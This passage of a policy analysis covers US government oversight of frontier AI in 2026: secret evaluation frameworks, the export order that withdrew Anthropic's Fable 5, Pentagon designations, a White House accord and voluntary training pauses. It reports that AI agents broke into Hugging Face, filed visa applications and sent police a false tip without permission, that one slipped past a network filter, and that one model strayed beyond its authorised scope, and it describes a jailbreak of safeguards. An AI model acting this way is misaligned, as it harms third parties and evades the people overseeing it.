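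Secrecy causes practical problems for developers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it can on most federal standards. In the hypothetical benchmark of 50 networks, a developer whose model took over nine of them would not know how close it was to the limit. To ask the government, it would have to show officials the model.

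The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A published list of tests would show attackers which capabilities worry the government, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tests. But these reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who conducts a review, how long a company waits for an answer and how officials select trusted partners. The framework is not classified, as The Next Web points out, but the White House has chosen not to release it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

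People who want less regulation also make this objection. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors, Nolan reports. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", and even companies that publish their weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Being chosen as a trusted partner is also commercially valuable, because a security firm that gets a powerful model a month early can fix its clients' systems before its rivals can. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing partners.

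Cyber capability is a narrow test of danger. A model that is mediocre at hacking would stay below the order's threshold even if it gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen. CAISI examines biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements. The benchmark also measures what a model can do, while the summer's incidents depended just as much on how models behaved when a task proved difficult. Two models with the same hacking score could differ greatly in how reliably they stay within their instructions.

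A developer can also decline, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out might be less likely to win government contracts or be selected as a trusted partner. The large American developers have so far chosen to take part. A foreign company may be less willing, since it would have to give its best model to an American intelligence agency. If the reports about the framework are accurate, it excludes models with public weights, including the Chinese models that most worry the US government, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

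The largest gap concerns internal deployment. If companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, they will already have trained them, tested them and perhaps used them in their own work for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent it. The limit on employees' access does cover internal use, which is unusual in American oversight, but it starts only when the company hands over the model and lasts at most 30 days.

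### The case for asking instead of ordering

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary system. Officials had a framework 60 days after Trump signed the order and had reviewed Astra about a month later. Congress could not have passed a licensing law in that time, let alone staffed an agency to apply it. Officials can also raise the threshold as models improve, without new legislation. California's SB 53, by contrast, sets its computing-power threshold in the statute, and that threshold may become a poor guide to capability as developers learn to train models more efficiently.

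Government testers know things that companies and private evaluators do not. NSA staff may know which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and how well a military network's defences hold up. They can use that knowledge to test a model, then tell the developer only that the model needs stronger safeguards. Testers would have this advantage even if participation were mandatory, but it depends on trust. A developer is more likely to explain how its model works to officials it sees as partners than to officials preparing a penalty.

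OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some support to the view that companies cooperate more when they are not compelled to. It let federal officials test an unreleased model, while California's attorney general complains that it provided little in response to his subpoena. However, the attorney general was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, and most companies become guarded in that position. Companies can also cooperate under compulsion. Drug companies discuss their trials with FDA reviewers at length because they need the agency's approval.

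Voluntary access also lets evaluators experiment with methods before anyone writes them into law. UK AISI learned in July that its network controls were inadequate, and it could change them at once. If a statute had prescribed the test, every developer might have had to repeat the same error until the government amended the rules. This is a reason to be cautious about prescribing test procedures in legislation, but a weaker reason for letting developers refuse tests, since a law could require access and let evaluators choose the method.

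Before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic complained that safety reviews were inconsistent and hoped the framework would make them more predictable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. An unpublished framework can help only as long as officials choose to follow it. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer cannot rely on it in court if its review runs past 30 days or a competitor gets easier treatment.

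## The Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, government testers in the United States and Britain helped it look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may supply to foreigners. It has no power to license AI models. The order was the first known use of export-control law against a particular frontier model, according to a commentary in National Law Review.

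### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had warned that without its safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

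Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A customer's lawsuit later alleged that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone by midnight, the R Street Institute writes.

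Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a named item. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The department did not publish its letter to Anthropic.

A second letter, on 26 June, allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Officials knew who the Mythos users were, mainly organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models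 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off any Americans. But the information an online service usually has about a customer, such as an email address, payment card and approximate location, does not prove citizenship. Judging by location, for example, would misclassify both an American on holiday in Rome and a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

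Business customers made the problem harder. If an Ohio company built Fable 5 into a program that checks its code, the requests would reach Anthropic from the company's server, regardless of who typed them. Anthropic would have had to rely on the company to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who used the program. Some requests also come from automated agents, without anyone typing them.

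The worldwide shutdown resulted from the deadline as much as from the rule. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents or limited access to companies that vouched for their staff. A developer that already checked its users' citizenship could have complied with the same letter and kept serving Americans.

### How serious the flaw was

Officials had reportedly heard that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. If so, a criminal could have used Fable 5 much as a trusted partner used Mythos 5. A senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The remark suggests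 that both the flaw and the company's response influenced the decision.

Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. The company distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. No tester had found one for Fable 5, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

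Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

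Anthropic was testing its own product with a lot of money at stake, but its results are specific enough for Amazon or a competitor to check. If the results hold up, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used another model. Officials had less evidence when they sent the letter. They had to guess whether a technique that opened a small gap might soon open a larger one, and a wrong guess could have left a hospital without its network. That risk better justifies a short pause to repeat the tests than 18 days of controls.

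### The terms of the return

When he lifted the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports. Anthropic gives a fuller list of its commitments:

- Government evaluators will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
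- The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them see its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing capacity for testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded to get its models back. Some of the commitments, such as providing computing capacity for government research, have little to do with the flaw that Amazon found.

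The fix was a new classifier to catch requests that used Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that programmers make when trying to fix their own code.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Only Anthropic has made this verdict public, and officials told CAISI that same month to stop publishing its assessments. If Anthropic has reported it correctly, the verdict is awkward for the department, because its own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led it to issue an emergency order.

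Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Four weeks earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review and states that the review does not require developers to get permission for new models.

### A novel use of export law

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the June letter. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

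Export law had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 Biden administration rule covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, and Fable 5 customers received only the model's answers, not its weights. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter does not identify any item for which Fable 5 is necessary.

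The letter also treated remote access as an export. Letting a programmer in Toronto use Fable 5 required a licence, even if the model ran on a server elsewhere and she received only text and code in reply. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had concluded that using cloud software in this way is not an export, because the user doesn't receive the software's technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June.

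A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown's lawyers infer from this that Commerce lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt about existing powers. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they record the department's own interpretation. Commerce could change that interpretation, but in the letter it simply assumes a different one.

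The order's reach is another difficulty. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, as an essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out, but Commerce restricted every foreign national, even a Canadian programmer with no ties to any government. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities are a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could answer that Chinese or Russian agents would easily have evaded a narrower rule by hiding behind foreign companies and false identities, although they could hide behind American identities too.

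### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, raised these objections in a lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June. Its software developers in Canada had lost Fable 5 overnight, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and that the company had a contractual right to use the model. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime.

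Anthropic did not join the suit and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. A developer in that position has good reason to negotiate, because the department can lift its order in a day, while a court may take months. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from much of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

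Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No judge ruled on whether a model is controlled technology or whether remote access to one is an export. The department can make the same claims again, and the next developer to receive such a letter will know no more than Anthropic did about whether the letter is lawful.

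### GPT-5.6's limited first release

OpenAI accepted a restriction without any known order. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do. At the government's request, it would first release them to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with officials. According to Mondaq, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best way to reach a broader release in the coming weeks. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

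The delay was short, and OpenAI may have thought it sensible anyway, since a small group of customers can find problems before a wider release. But the request came while Fable 5 was still off the market, and if OpenAI had refused, Commerce could have sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had pressured Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of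 its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

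Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The designation at issue required a risk of sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. It then conceded that the company cannot access the model once the Pentagon has installed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later update. Lin found that the government's real aim was to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and that the company had been given no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract.

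On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Lin had instead described the two disputed limits as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

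The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

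A designated developer loses customers but can still train and release models. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could have reduced its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more to other developers, because the government could now exclude a company from military work for training its model to refuse tasks that officials want done. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* raises the same possibility. In March the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for placing too many limits on the Pentagon's own use of a model, and in June Commerce acted because the company's limits on everyone else's use of another model were apparently too weak. These positions are compatible, but a developer that wants to stay on good terms with both departments has no written rule to follow.

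### A fast power without a published test

The June order took effect faster than a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission could have. Less than seven hours after the letter arrived, nobody could use a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Congress had passed no law on licensing models, and the government did not have to prove anything to a judge first.

However, export law regulates who receives a product, not whether it is safe. The letter did not apply to Americans, although an American criminal could have exploited the flaw in Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Using export law this way also depends on the developer running its model on computers it controls.

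Anthropic had no published standard showing what kind of flaw would lead to an order, how much evidence officials needed or what would satisfy them. The company argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Drug regulation suggests that a published process can be fast enough for an emergency. The Food and Drug Administration can halt a clinical trial by telephone, but its regulations list the permitted grounds, and it must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. Commerce could do something similar under existing law. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that it publish a control in a temporary category of the export list, with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer.

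Anthropic has begun drafting a standard for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A common scale would help officials and companies discuss the severity of a jailbreak in the same terms. But the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks it would score, and it would not establish who has the authority to order a shutdown.

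Unlike most American measures, the order also restricted what Anthropic could do internally. For two weeks the company needed a licence to let its own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's lawyers warn that, on a broad reading, developers might need licences for foreign engineers who build or maintain their AI systems. Under that reading, a letter about an unreleased model could keep many of a developer's researchers from working on it, and so slow its development. Commerce is not known to have tried this, though officials have since threatened to use export controls again.

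## The White House accord and the companies' own pauses

Three months after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, the White House tried a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document in which each company promised to police itself. In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own training, a step no American regulator is known to have ordered a developer to take.

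### One text under two names

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony, but his company is not one of the six signatories.

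Commentators also write about a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which can sound like a second agreement. It is the accord's own title, as Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* makes clear, and the trade press was already using it the next day, for example Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

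1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

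If an agent in training connects to a website it should not reach, the first layer's software should raise an alarm. The internal team should have tested that alarm beforehand, perhaps by staging an escape. The auditor should check whether anyone ran that test, and the directors should hear about it if nobody did.

Under the accord each company engages its own evaluator, much as banks and listed companies engage their own auditors. Jay Clayton, who now leads the administration's AI policy, used to regulate listed companies as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a listed company's auditor answers to a public regulator as well as to its client. Since 2002 an American oversight board has registered and inspected these auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Nobody inspects the work of the evaluators engaged under the accord.

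The accord also sets no deadlines. It does not define "independent", require anyone to publish an audit or specify what a company must do with a model that fails one. A developer could hire an evaluator next year, give it access to one product and still claim to have kept its commitments. The accord's coverage of training is its most ambitious part, because most American bodies that oversee AI developers have no authority at that stage.

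Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. He also described it as "almost a constitution", according to *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by KQED. Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology week were delighted that the White House did not want to regulate them, the report says. The signatories accept in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework in many ways a positive step but one that leaves other governance questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

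### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social network on 4 October. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. All the known government members have other full-time jobs.

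No act of Congress created the Force. Trump signed an executive order on the day of the accord, but it only tells agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A president can ask his own officials to coordinate their work, but he needs a statute to give them new powers over private companies, so the Force depends on the powers its members' agencies already had. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

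Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force had adopted its charter by 15 October. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the deadline is in February 2027 if the count began with the charter. At its first meeting, it assigned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology a report on risks. It also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and procedures for companies to report breaches, according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*. The members did not discuss new laws or regulations.

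Kupor suggested a larger role for the government in a television interview on 12 October, proposing that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance and bring enforcement cases. "We’re not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. His proposal would fill the accord's largest gap, but it would need either a statute or an agency willing to stretch its existing powers.

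### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

The Force's first test came within a week. In late September Anthropic had discovered that its models had again acted on outside systems without permission, and on 8 October it told the State Department about one case. A model under test had filled in the department's public form for non-immigrant visas once in May and 19 times in August. Officials had processed none of the applications, and the model had not broken into any system. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes both incidents and includes the Force's full reply.

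In that 9 October reply, the Force demanded that Anthropic be open with the affected organisations and the public, and help anyone it had harmed. It then demanded that every company disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with the police. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

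The demand has little legal basis. The statement cites no statute and names no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, apparently the accord, and tells them to "honor their obligations", but none of the accord's four layers requires them to notify the government. The Force's charter reportedly proposes to examine whether the law should require companies to report breaches, which suggests that current law does not clearly require it. For now the demand is political, though the FTC's chairman helped make it and his agency can investigate a company that ignores it.

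"Immediately" is also ambiguous. Anthropic took up to two weeks to tell the State Department after discovering the incidents, and by then more than four months had passed since the first visa application. Faster notification would have shortened only the two weeks. The longer delay before discovery came from weak monitoring, which the accord's first two layers are supposed to correct.

### What happens to a company that does not cooperate

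Michael has been the most explicit about penalties. On 19 October he told The Information, a technology publication, that the government could use export controls and other administrative tools on companies that do not cooperate. The Korean broadcaster SBS's account of the interview, *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, reports that he cited the June order against Anthropic as an example. He also compared developers who ask for stricter regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car.

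The threat is credible because the government has done it before, but it is also vague. A commentary from the Cato Institute objects that nobody has said which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or at what point a company has broken them. It suggests the arrangement may be "jawboning", in which officials use pressure to get what they could not lawfully order, and warns that a president could punish a company for a chatbot's political answers under the pretext of safety. People who want tougher oversight have reason to share part of this objection, since developers still have no published standard to meet, just as Anthropic had none in June.

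Michael does not want rules that apply before release. In September he argued for enforcing existing laws when products fail, and doubted that any regulation would have stopped the Hugging Face breach. He also suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks (BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). On 4 November he promised that within "the next week or two" the Force would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers. He warned that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Listing existing laws would clarify the government's powers but would not add to them.

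The next day the Justice Department founded a Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from Clayton's group, though news reports often call that a task force too. The department's unit pursues foreign governments, international criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI technology. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its announced purpose involves AI developers mainly as potential victims and does not include checking their safety work.

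### Five halts and delays

The companies had begun to restrict their own work while officials were still deciding what to demand. OpenAI first paused after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks many times and successful attempts shape its later behaviour. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations. It had stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated computer systems in which models practise, and had halted external cyber evaluations.

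OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Both explanations may be right, since OpenAI disclosed the incidents at about the same time.

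Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of the report. Anthropic announced the latest of the five measures, a delay to its training, on 30 November.

No regulator is known to have required any of them.

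| Measure | Made public in 2026 | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | 18 August | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | 31 August | Several weeks | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI pauses training, tests and other use of its most capable models with tools | By 25 September | Until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
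| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Open-ended when reported | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic delays training | 30 November | Six weeks | Training records, if Anthropic shows them to an evaluator |

A pause in training is harder to verify than a pause in releases, which anyone can observe. A regulator would learn little from measuring a data centre's electricity use, because the company could switch the same chips from training to answering customers' questions. To confirm a pause, an inspector would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and enough knowledge of the company's projects to recognise a forbidden training run recorded under another name.

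Outside evaluators may soon be able to check whether a company has really paused training. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported. The accord's external auditors could also check pauses if companies included them in their contracts. For now, the main deterrent to a false claim is the risk of legal action. A developer that invented a pause could face a deception case from the FTC, or a securities case if it had misled investors.

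The scope of each pause matters as much as its length. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for one purpose, and Anthropic stopped using some of its environments. Both companies could continue other research and keep selling their existing models. OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, but its wording allows work without tools, and OpenAI decides what counts as a tool.

### Faster than a law

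Supporters of self-restraint can point out that these measures reached training and internal use, where the summer's incidents began, without any legislation. Companies also acted on evidence that officials might never have seen. The White House's review measures how well a model can hack, whereas OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour the company found in its own tests. A statute written in 2025 would probably not have made "staying within authorised scope" a condition of release.

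In September, Zuckerberg similarly implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If companies will stop when they find a problem, a regulator that makes everyone stop may burden companies without adding any benefit.

In 2026 the companies restrained themselves faster than Congress acted, but more slowly than an agency with a power it was willing to use. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, but the company did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July and did not announce its first pause until 18 August. In June, by contrast, Commerce's letter took Fable 5 off the market within an evening.

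It is also unclear how voluntary the pauses were. By late September, OpenAI faced an FTC investigation, demands from state attorneys general and a White House that had already shut down a competitor's model. A company in that position may pause because it fears what officials will do next. If so, the pauses are partly a result of government power, and companies might pause less often if they had less to fear from it.

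### As long as the company chooses

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

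If Anthropic found that a model in training could help someone design a pathogen, and its defences against theft of the weights were not ready, its old policy would have required it to stop. The new policy would let it continue if OpenAI or Google were close behind, and explain its reasons in a risk report. A reasonable argument for continuing is that if the most careful developer stops alone, the others will reach the same capability anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will lose its influence over how the industry handles the danger. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so this exception weakens the pledge most when competitors are close.

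OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, has a comparable clause. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Neither company needed permission for its change, and no regulator could have enforced the earlier versions, except perhaps by arguing that customers had relied on them.

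After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still paused its riskier training environments in August and delayed training in November, when several competitors had models of similar strength. This complicates the pessimistic reading, because the company evidently did not need a binding promise to stop. But those halts lasted weeks, and a company can pause for a few weeks without losing its competitive position. The pledge would have mattered most if safeguards took a year to build, and nothing in 2026 tested whether a developer would wait that long.

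When one company pauses, its competitors keep working. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within a week of OpenAI's second pause. Developers could lose less ground by pausing together, but American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, and the accord's signatories have agreed only to meet regularly about standards and best practices. Each company therefore decides for itself when it has been cautious enough, and any ground it loses by pausing is its own loss.

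## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Most of these companies had already published such plans, but they could rewrite or ignore them without breaking any AI-specific law. California's SB 53 makes it punishable to break such a plan, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages until 2028. When he signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

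### How the three laws came to resemble each other

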